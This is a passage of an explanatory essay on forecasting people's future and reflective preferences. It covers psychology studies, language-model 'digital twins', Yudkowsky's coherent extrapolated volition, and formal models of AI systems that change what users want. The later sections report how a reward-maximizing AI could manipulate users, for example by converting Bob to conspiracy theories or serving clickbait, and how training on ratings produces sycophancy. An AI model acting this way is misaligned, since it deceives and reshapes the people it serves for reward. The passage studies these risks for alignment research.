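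The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more basic problem, which the blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone who scores 50 for extraversion expects her score to change by 15 points but doesn't know in which direction. Her best prediction is halfway between 35 and 65, which is 50, so she appears to expect no change. The questions about preferences have a similar problem. A person who thinks each of her five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing will answer "the same" five times, although she expects two of them to change. According to the post, the illusion largely disappeared when readers reanalysed the data, though only some of the data could be reanalysed. One follow-up study avoids the problem because it asked 1,163 people directly how much they had changed or would change as a person. They too expected less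 change than they remembered.

Later studies followed the same people over time. In 2019 Harris and Busseri used a long-running American survey to compare the life satisfaction people predicted with what they reported about nine years later, and concluded that most people didn't show the illusion. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that people changed by 0.15 points more than they had predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that only 36 per cent of people had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent expected too much. Ellenberg's objection also applies to the 0.15 points, because participants gave a best guess of a future score, so even unbiased people would seem to predict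 too little change.

*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tracked 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, predicted changes were 0.72 standard deviations smaller than actual ones, but this result is open to the same objection, and the pattern did not appear on the ten-item personality test that Quoidbach and colleagues had used. The finding that students expected more improvement than occurred, by 0.22 standard deviations, is more secure. In the first study, those whose personality scores fell by an average of 12 points had predicted a rise of nearly 4.

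For Maya's choice, the direction of change matters more than the amount. If she expects her rating of the charity to move by three points but doesn't know which way, its expected rating is still 5. The likely change gives her a reason to avoid irreversible decisions, but no reason to prefer the charity today. But if she wrongly believes she will become more generous, she could give away money that her later self would want back.

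People may also underestimate how much others change. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants thought personality traits changed less than nearly all the other characteristics. Data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average personality changes were about as large as changes in income, self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often larger. If people misjudge change like this, a discount for weak connectedness will also be inaccurate, because participants in Bartels and Rips's studies could only report how much they expected to change.

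### Projection bias and predicted feelings

The economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described a related error in 2003, now known as projection bias. As Molouki and colleagues summarise it, people overestimate how far their present preferences will last. A simple way to model the error is

predicted rating = (1 − α) × true future rating + α × present rating

where α is the strength of the bias. If α is 0.7, Maya will predict that her ten-year self would rate the house at 7.2 and the charity at 6.2. These are the figures she reached by giving that self 30 per cent of the weight. She may sincerely believe that she is deferring to her later self while her present self has most of the say. Unlike a person who knows she is uncertain, she sees no reason to look for a better forecast.

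Psychologists have more evidence about predictions of feelings, which they call affective forecasting. The best-known finding is the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect us. In two small samples of 42 and 96 people, *Be optimistic or be cautious?* reports that participants overestimated their emotional reactions to decisions about sharing money by between 0.34 and 0.64 standard deviations. But *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that other studies have found underestimates or accurate forecasts. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes an argument by Levine and colleagues that much of the bias comes from how researchers ask their questions. They think people can predict their feelings about an event quite well but overestimate its effect on how they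 will feel in general.

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 people to predict their feelings for the next day and the next week. On a 100-point scale, participants overestimated the next day's positive feelings by two or three points. They overestimated the week's negative feelings by 8 points compared with what they remembered afterwards, and by 16 compared with what they reported during the week. In a second study, 69 people slightly overestimated how bad an unpleasant event later that day would make them feel.

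The forecasts distinguished cheerful people from gloomy ones much better than they distinguished a person's good days from her bad days. Someone whose forecasts were generally 10 points higher than other people's felt about 8 or 9 points better. But when a person forecast a day 10 points better than her own average, it turned out only about 3 points better. To know how reflection would change her mind, Maya needs a prediction of how she will depart from her usual self, which is harder than predicting what she is usually like.

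### How stable people's values are

A person's present values would be a good starting point for predicting her future judgments if values rarely changed. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. They measured whether those who cared more than others about a value, such as security or achievement, still did so later. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, held one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the whole period.

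These figures make values look less stable than they probably are. If all the change between consecutive surveys had been lasting and independent, the correlation after six intervals would have fallen to 0.53⁶, or about 0.02. It was still 0.44, so much of the change must have been temporary or due to imprecise measurement. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier research in which the correlation was only 0.75 after six weeks, which is too short a time for many people's values to have changed permanently.

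Even so, with a correlation of 0.44, people's answers today account for only about a fifth of the variation in their answers 12 years later (0.44² ≈ 0.19). Stability also varies greatly between people. Leijen and colleagues compared how each person ranked nine values at the start and at the end. The correlation averaged 0.61, but it was below 0.47 for a quarter of participants, and a few had almost reversed their order. The average was 0.64 for baby boomers and 0.48 for millennials, so a young Maya should rely less on her present values to predict her future ones than an older Maya should.

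The 1,599 participants had answered every survey, which may make them unusual. Smallenbroek and Stanciu therefore analysed 10,860 people from the same Dutch panel, including many who had taken part only a few times, and again found that values change during adulthood, especially among younger people. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues studied 1,209 German peace activists over 18 years and 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. Values kept changing up to about age 40. Concern for other people and society grew with age in both groups, while the importance of success and power declined.

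This gives Maya a reason to expect her rating of the charity to rise, but a weak one, because the trend is an average and growing older is not the same as reflecting.

### Machines that predict individuals

Someone else's forecast might be more accurate than Maya's own. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which an AI system interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the original simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and tried also giving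 the model each person's answers to other survey questions.

| How the answers were predicted | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

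The best simulation closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of giving everyone the most common answer and people's own consistency, which reflects substantial knowledge of the individuals. This is more informative than its score of 92 per cent (72.8 divided by 79.5), because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same measure without any such knowledge. In games played for real money, the extra information about each person brought no improvement.

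Other researchers call such simulations digital twins, and their results are mixed. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins of 2,058 Americans with an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after dividing by people's own consistency. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for twins with rich personal data and 0.746 for twins with demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629, because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. This credit also helps generic predictions, which may partly explain why personal data made so little difference. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly finds that many models achieve a low average error in predicting personality by staying close to typical scores. Such predictions are rarely far wrong, but they are least accurate for unusual people.

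All of these studies test whether a machine can reproduce what someone thinks now, and fewer studies test whether it can predict what that person will think later. *LifeSentence* (2026) presents a language model trained on the histories of about 65,000 Germans. The model predicted life events and their timing much better than earlier methods, but it doesn't predict opinions. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a method closer to Maya's problem. A model uses someone's opinion and another person's reply to estimate how likely the first person is to change her mind within one online discussion, rather than over years of thought.

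Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, simulated how households change their views of the economy as news arrives. Their simulated index correlated at 0.975 with the official American index, but repeating the previous month's figure gave 0.967. For month-to-month changes, the simulation's correlation was 0.48, against 0.37 for a language model asked to forecast the index directly. To check the simulation against changes in real people's views, they also ran a preregistered survey of 1,034 American adults, questioning them three times between September and November 2026. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only three months, and people were reacting to economic news rather than reconsidering their values.

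### Predicting a view after reflection

A model could match all of Maya's present answers and still be no help in predicting what she would think after ten years of reflection. Suppose 100 people study a question carefully and 30 of them change their minds. A model that reproduces everyone's original answer will predict 70 of the final answers correctly but miss all 30 changes.

Deliberative polls can be used to test forecasts of what people will think after reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this format, in which organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2019 the organisers of America in One Room brought together more than 500 American voters for a weekend, and researchers surveyed them again about a year later, along with a control group.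 The follow-up matters because a view that lasts only until people go home may have come more from the mood in the room than from the arguments.

To turn such a poll into a test of prediction, researchers would need to record a forecast for each participant before the discussions began and include a control group that answers the same questions without deliberating. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their answers after two weeks with no deliberation, so without a control group a forecaster could get credit for predicting noise. The forecasts should also be more accurate than assuming that nobody changes, assuming that everyone shifts by the group's average, or asking participants to predict their own later answers.

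The organisers could also give different groups the same material in different orders. If the order affected people's final views, as it did with Maya's two books about the charity, the best forecast would be a range of views with a probability for each. More data about Maya might narrow the range, but it couldn't show which order she should choose.

A weekend of deliberation resembles Maya's week with the facts much more than her ten years of reflection. Researchers could test longer forecasts by giving a model the Dutch panel members' answers from 2008 and asking it to predict their answers in 2020, provided the model had not already seen the later data. This would show whether the model can predict how people change over a decade, but few panel members will have spent that decade reflecting. To test predictions of the ten-year self, researchers would have to recruit people willing to study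 and deliberate for years and wait for them to finish, which is impossible for the thousand-year self.

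## AI systems told to serve people's reflective interests

An AI system that tries to do what people would want after more thought has to act on forecasts that nobody can check beforehand. It also needs a rule for how much each forecast self counts. Yudkowsky proposed such a rule in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) for a future AI far more intelligent than people. He distinguished a person's decision from their "volition", which is what they want in a fuller sense. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is A and his volition is B. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. It would then act where these volitions agree.

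### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky described three ways that working out a volition can go badly, though he called his terms for them ad hoc and expected to replace those terms.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. Maya's view of the charity has a lot of spread if it depends on which of two books she happens to read first.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled about a banana if she would not want it once she had it, but would complain indignantly if she didn't get it.
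- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person, and how firm the steps are that lead to it.

At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the volition once she heard it explained. At a medium distance, it would seem obvious to her only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, which is different from outrageous. Maya's one-week self is at a short distance, and her ten-year self is probably at a medium one. Her thousand-year self, who wants to fund a project Maya can make no sense of, is at a long distance. Yudkowsky's distance is therefore closest to a measure of how intelligible the volition is to the person, and has little to do with time.

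Yudkowsky thought that people who help each other should stop at the short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. A politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests shouldn't be trusted. But Yudkowsky didn't think the same limit suited a superintelligent AI. If Fred orders such a system to stop arguing and carry out a wish that will kill him, obeying hardly counts as help.

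### Why warnings should carry further than orders

Yudkowsky suggested that, for the AI, distance and spread should weaken a remote self's "do this" much faster than its "don't do that". He gave the example of an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but was probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

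One argument for the asymmetry is that a mistaken warning usually does less harm than a mistaken order. If Maya wrongly gives up the house, she can still use the money for something else, but if she wrongly funds the project, the money is gone. This argument works only when good alternatives remain. A mistaken warning against the only treatment for a fatal illness would do as much harm as any mistaken order.

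Yudkowsky wrote the rule for humanity as a whole and gave no numbers, but we can try it on Maya. Suppose a rating of 5 is neutral, so points above 5 count as "do this" and points below 5 count as "don't". The weight of a "do this" starts at 1 for the present Maya and halves with each step away from her, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while the weight of a "don't" falls only to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The thousand-year self's enthusiasm for the project then adds 5 × 0.125, or about 0.6, and her objection to the house subtracts 5 × 0.7, or 3.5.

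| How the weights fall | House | Charity | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halve at each step, neutral at 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | −7.6 |
| Warnings fade slowly, neutral at 5 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −11.3 |
| Warnings fade slowly, neutral at 2 | 7.9 | 7.4 | −2.8 |

In the second row, Maya gives to the charity. Without the thousand-year self, the house would win by 2.9 to 2, so that self's warning changes the decision. But the thousand-year self can't get the project funded, because she would have to rate it above 105 on a scale that stops at 10. This seems a sensible way to treat a self whose reasons Maya can't follow, and none of the simpler rules has this effect.

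### What counts as a warning?

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the rule. Lowering the neutral point from 5 to 2 makes the house win again, although no self has changed any rating. The charity wins only if the neutral point is above about 2.8. At 0, no self objects to any option, and the rule becomes an ordinary discount.

The neutral point matters even more if a warning is an absolute veto. If neutral is 5, every option gets a veto from at least one self, so Maya can't choose any of them. If only a rating of 0 counts as a veto, the thousand-year self blocks the house and the two nearest selves block the project, but Maya can still choose the charity.

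A natural neutral point is whatever happens if Maya does nothing, but doing nothing also has results. If she leaves the money in the bank, the charity buys fewer mosquito nets. And if the project will collapse without her, the warning "don't let the project die" is effectively an order to fund it. The cheesecake example depends on the same distinction between destroying something and failing to provide it.

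Yudkowsky's essay contains part of an answer. A warning rules out a narrow range of possible futures, while an order steers towards a narrow range, so "do nothing except fund the project" is an order however it is phrased. An AI that followed this distinction would also have to consider warnings together, because if Maya must choose one of her three options, warnings against the house and the charity add up to an order to fund the project. The AI would still need a way to measure how much of the future a warning excludes, and this measure, like the number of hypothetical selves, depends on how someone divides up the possibilities.

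### Second thoughts and criticism

Before finishing his essay on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky demoted its rule that change should need far more agreement than obstruction. He had come to see coherent extrapolated volition as a way of asking people what system they want, not as the system they would live under. The rule would make the programmers' first attempt hard to replace, so he decided that it belonged in the starting design only if it would not get in the way of better rules. This is a serious objection to any such asymmetry, because caution about remote selves also protects the starting point from correction.

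Yudkowsky was equally unsure about giving present people a veto. An American of 1800 who could see the country in 2000 might have welcomed the end of slavery and recoiled from interracial marriage. Something about a good future will horrify people today, so a veto could block real progress. He considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He thought the programmers could switch the system off but must not steer it. He would let people's medium-distance volitions decide whether to trust incomprehensible ones, and he wanted there to be a comprehensible reason for that trust. In Maya's case, the decision would fall to her ten-year self, who doesn't endorse her thousand-year self.

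Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, describes it as far too difficult for a first advanced AI, which should carry out limited tasks instead. It also says that if people's volitions agree on not being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone. If people seem to agree on nothing, the programmers have probably defined volition badly. One person's preferences may also be circular, as when she prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. The AI could still help by letting her choose her own topping and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

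The result of bargaining can depend heavily on what happens if it fails, as a note added in 2023 shows. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, one of them, chosen at random, becomes dictator. Suppose also that 1 per cent of them want to create a hell for everyone else. If a good future is worth 1, no future 0 and the hell −100, the expected value of failure for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than no future. The cruel minority could therefore demand almost everything in exchange for an agreement. The critic Thomas Cederborg pointed this out, and Yudkowsky accepted it as more than enough reason to reject a random dictator as the fallback. The same could happen among one person's selves if they bargained this way and one of them hated what the others valued.

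Others doubt that extrapolation will produce agreement. The forum post *CEV*, named after the proposal's usual abbreviation, compares a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian, whose ideologies have little bearing on how they treat their neighbours but a great deal on how they would redesign the universe. If extrapolation gives more weight to people's grand ideals, they will disagree more, so the post recommends finding what people agree on before extrapolating. One reply was that most of this disagreement comes from abstract thinking, and that people might differ less if they pictured living in the worlds they recommend. That may be true of some utopias, but Maya's ten-year and thousand-year selves could both picture the project vividly and still disagree about its value.

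Another commenter proposed that the AI should act only on what a group's current and idealized minds have in common, so that actual people keep some control. If something is "in common" when both rate it at least 5, the present Maya has the charity in common with her ten-year self and nothing in common with her thousand-year self.

### A model of preferences that an AI can change

Yudkowsky's AI only had to predict what people would come to want. An AI that talks to someone every day also affects what she comes to want, and may make her easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

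They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the AI takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with a certain probability. A reward function *R* scores each step, and the AI looks for the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues added the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her ratings. The AI's action can change θ as well as *s*, and each θ has its own reward function. The total score of a series of steps is

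Σₜ *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

but it has no value until someone decides which θ to use at each step. This is the problem of weighting a person's selves again. If one policy is best by every θ that could come about, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise the model alone doesn't determine what the AI should do.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. If the AI shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone totals 30. Showing him theories throughout totals 100, because he scores the first step at −100 and the next two at 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because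 that totals 20 and converting him totals 0.

The answer depends on which self's scores the AI uses. Three steps of conspiracy theories total −300 by the initial Bob's standards and 300 by the final Bob's. An AI that maximizes the final Bob's score would convert him even if it had only one step, since the converted Bob would approve of his own conversion in retrospect.

Carroll and colleagues point out that if the initial Bob objected more strongly, with a score low enough to outweigh all the later pleasure, the converted Bob could raise his own scores too, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever. Adding Bob's scores over time also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, and equal weighting faces the same problem of a common scale.

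### Eight answers and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, each of which uses different selves to judge the AI. The table shows what each objective would lead the AI to do in Bob's case and in a case adapted from Parfit. In the second case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would hate being one.

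| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
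| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, but the AI may not affect how he develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self that could come about | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

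An AI that uses the initial self's judgment can still have a motive to change the person, as Derek's case shows. His present ambition is best served by a life that will turn him against it, and the AI will keep him in that life however unhappy he becomes. The initial self can also be a bad starting point. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one.

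An AI that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to manipulate people slowly, but it can still have an incentive to use quick tricks. It would serve clickbait, for example, because people click on it now and lose trust in the system only later. A longer horizon accounts for this loss of trust, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But it also gives the AI more time to gain reward by changing people. Carroll and colleagues proved this for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the person's average long-run score can be higher after the change than it ever could be without it, an AI that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

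They class coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward because it judges everything from one idealized standpoint. This works if someone has chosen the right standpoint, and the rules for weighting selves are meant to settle which one that is. Even then, the AI may lead the person away from that standpoint, as it would if it privileged the ambitious Derek.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid all the bad influence in these two cases but are too cautious for many purposes. An AI that is not allowed to affect how someone develops can hardly teach her anything. ParetoUD allows a policy only if every self that could come about considers the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. From the allowed policies, it selects one for which no other allowed policy is better for some self without being worse for another.

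Suppose Maya's first three selves could come about, the thousand-year self could not, and all four would rate leaving the money in the bank at 5. The charity passes, with ratings of 5, 7 and 9 from the first three. The house fails because the ten-year self rates it 3, and the project fails with everyone. If we also count the thousand-year self, her rating of 3 rules out the charity too, and the AI must leave the money in the bank. Carroll and colleagues considered only selves that could come about, and they note that counting others would make this test stricter.

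Their most revealing case has the same structure and numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Most people would be more willing to let the AI nudge Diana than convert Bob. Yet any formula that uses only the states, actions and scores must treat the two cases alike. The tests for telling improvement from corruption could separate the cases, but they depend on how the change happens, which the model leaves out.

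### Adding limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, and that a rule as cautious as ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their claim that doing nothing always meets the ParetoUD standard is slightly overstated. Doing nothing always passes the first test, but it fails the standard whenever some other policy is better for one self and worse for none.

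Their own proposal has an AI aim at a person's well-being, as best it can estimate this, within several limits. One is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person, looking back at the end, is not too dissatisfied with what happened. On its own this has the weakness of the final-reward objective, since the converted Bob looks back with pleasure. Two further limits help. The AI may not make factual errors worse if they affect what the person wants, which would stop it from feeding Bob falsehoods but would let it nudge Diana. It also may not change people's preferences too much or too fast. Kanwal and Tran measure its influence at time *t* as

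Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ | the AI's policy], E[θₜ | a baseline policy])

where E is the expected value and *d* is some measure of distance. They cap both Δ(*t*) at each step and its sum over all the steps.

The cap has some odd effects. If we represent Maya's preferences by her ratings, her one-week self is 5 points away. With a cap of 4 points a week, the AI may not give her all the facts in one week, even though the present Maya endorses the self who has them. The sum also counts a lasting change again at every step, so a 5-point change that lasts ten weeks uses 50 points of the total. The AI could use fewer points by improving her judgment later. The formula also compares averages. If the AI is equally likely to raise or lower Maya's rating of the charity by 4 points, its measured influence is zero, although it will certainly change her mind.

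The baseline raises the same problem as the neutral point in Yudkowsky's rule. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may be suitable in some settings, while in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. They accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences already involve addiction or violence. They leave the baseline, the caps and the measure of distance for others to choose. Their framework usefully makes these choices visible, but they determine most of what the AI may do.

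### What Anthropic tells Claude

Developers already have to give their systems some guidance on whose wishes to follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, has argued that people have to choose which of their hypothetical selves to trust.

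Under its constitution, Claude should interpret people's immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a smoother essay probably doesn't want new content. Claude should also consider the goals behind a request, so if it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out. It should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

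This gives most of the weight to the present self and to hypothetical selves close to it. The user would readily recognise herself in the person who would be glad to hear about the other bugs. More remote selves may influence what Claude mentions, but they have little effect on what it does. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it her way. Yudkowsky recommended much the same for people helping their friends.

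If Maya asked for help buying the house, Claude could mention the maintenance costs, since knowing them would bring her judgment closer to that of her one-week self. It might also ask whether she had considered other uses for the money. If she still wanted the house, Claude should help her buy it.

The constitution uses a hypothetical self more directly when it treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This is a form of the endorsement rule in which the endorsing self has reflected, so the result depends on how long she reflects and where she starts. A student who has Claude write her essays might approve at midnight before a deadline, disapprove the next morning, and approve again in ten years if she never needed to write. Her reliance may also affect her answer, since someone who has stopped writing for herself may no longer miss it. Her approval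 would then resemble the converted Bob's.

Askell and colleagues write in Claude's constitution that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, because failing to help usually has a downside. This conflicts with the most cautious objectives. Under ParetoUD, for example, doing nothing is wrong only if some other policy is at least as good for every self. The constitution's view is more plausible for an assistant that people have chosen to consult, since sending someone away without an answer also affects their life. But it requires Claude to weigh possible harms against possible benefits case by case, mostly using its own judgment instead of fixed weights. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

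### Approval now and judgment later

All of these instructions are hard to follow if people's immediate reactions are a poor guide to what they will think later. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues classify this as close to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. An answer can earn a high rating by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out something unwelcome. Anthropic describes the resulting fault, sycophancy, as telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful, and reports that it has reduced this in its models.

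The rater in such training is a final self only in a narrow sense. She has read the answer, but she hasn't yet acted on it or found out whether it was right. If a model tells Maya that the house is a wonderful idea, she rates the answer within minutes of asking. She would be a better judge after paying for the repairs, but the training doesn't collect her rating then.

The strongest evidence of a gap between what people choose and what is good for them comes from social media. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment before the 2018 American election in which researchers removed a randomly chosen group's access to Facebook. The group followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Because the selection was random, these differences are unlikely to come from the kind of people who leave Facebook. They suggest that people can keep using a service that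 makes them feel worse. But people who feel better may not judge, on reflection, that they were right to leave, and a social media feed differs in many ways from an assistant that answers questions.

Some harms may never show up in any one user's judgment. Kanwal and Tran also cite research in which people did better creative work with help from generative AI, but their work became more alike. Each person could reasonably approve of the help, both at the time and years later, even if they would all prefer a more varied culture.

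Later approval is also an imperfect test of advice, because people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less. According to the research Kanwal and Tran review, this happens mostly when the original preferences were weak or uncertain. People are likely to ask an AI for advice when they are uncertain, so a user who is still happy with the advice a year later may be happy partly because she followed it.

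The problem is most serious for AI companions, since some people depend on them as their main source of emotional support. A user who says after a year that the companion has been good for her may be right, or the year may have changed what she wants from other people. Researchers could learn more by recording what users hope for at the start, randomly assigning some to a companion that encourages outside friendships, and questioning everyone a year later, including those who have stopped using their companion. This would show how encouraging outside friendships affects users' later judgments, but not which group's judgment to trust if each preferred the companion it had.

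### Paternalism and impulse

An AI that overrides a person's request based on what she would want on reflection can be accused of paternalism. One that does whatever she asks may serve her impulses at the expense of everything else she cares about. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where both objections have some force. Because of health problems, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food.

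If the assistant refuses, it can say that it is following Alice's own instruction. This is a much better defence than appealing to a hypothetical ideal Alice, because the earlier Alice was a real person who foresaw this situation and had good reasons. But the later Alice is real too, and she may have learned that her health has improved. A discount for distance would favour the later Alice when she orders, since she is the one choosing. Under the endorsement rule, the weight of the instruction would depend on whether she still accepts her earlier self's authority, and apparently she doesn't.

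The assistant can often avoid choosing between them. It could remind Alice of her instruction and ask whether anything has changed. If she had asked for a waiting period, it could hold her to it, as a binding pension form holds Fernando. Reminders and delays give a nearby hypothetical self the chance to become the actual one and decide for herself. They help much less with remote selves, because no acceptable delay will turn Alice into someone who has reflected for ten years.

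An AI has better grounds for resisting some desires than others. In the discussion of *CEV*, one commenter suggests asking whether a heroin addict's earlier selves would have wanted her craving gone, and whether she would be glad to be rid of it if little else about her changed. The answer to both questions is usually yes for an addict's craving, but no for a love of music. The questions are useful because they involve selves quite close to the actual person. But they only help identify suspect desires, and an assistant needs a further reason to act against one.

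The AI's power also matters. A friend who says nothing while Fred makes a bad purchase respects his independence, but the same reason would not easily excuse a system that could grant any wish and granted one it knew would kill him. Greater power therefore strengthens the case for listening to warnings from more distant selves. It also makes a false forecast more dangerous, which is a reason to limit how the AI responds to such a warning. The AI might explain the danger, ask for confirmation or decline to help, while leaving Fred free to go ahead without it.

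The charge of paternalism is strongest when the person can't find out what the AI has assumed about her. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to shape what their users want. A claim about someone's reflective interests is also easy to make and hard to refute. If Claude steered Maya away from the house because of a forecast about her ten-year self, she could reasonably ask to see the forecast and the reasons behind it. She might recognise herself in it and change her mind. If she didn't, she would have no more reason to defer to it than Fred has to defer to the politician who insists he knows what Fred really wants.
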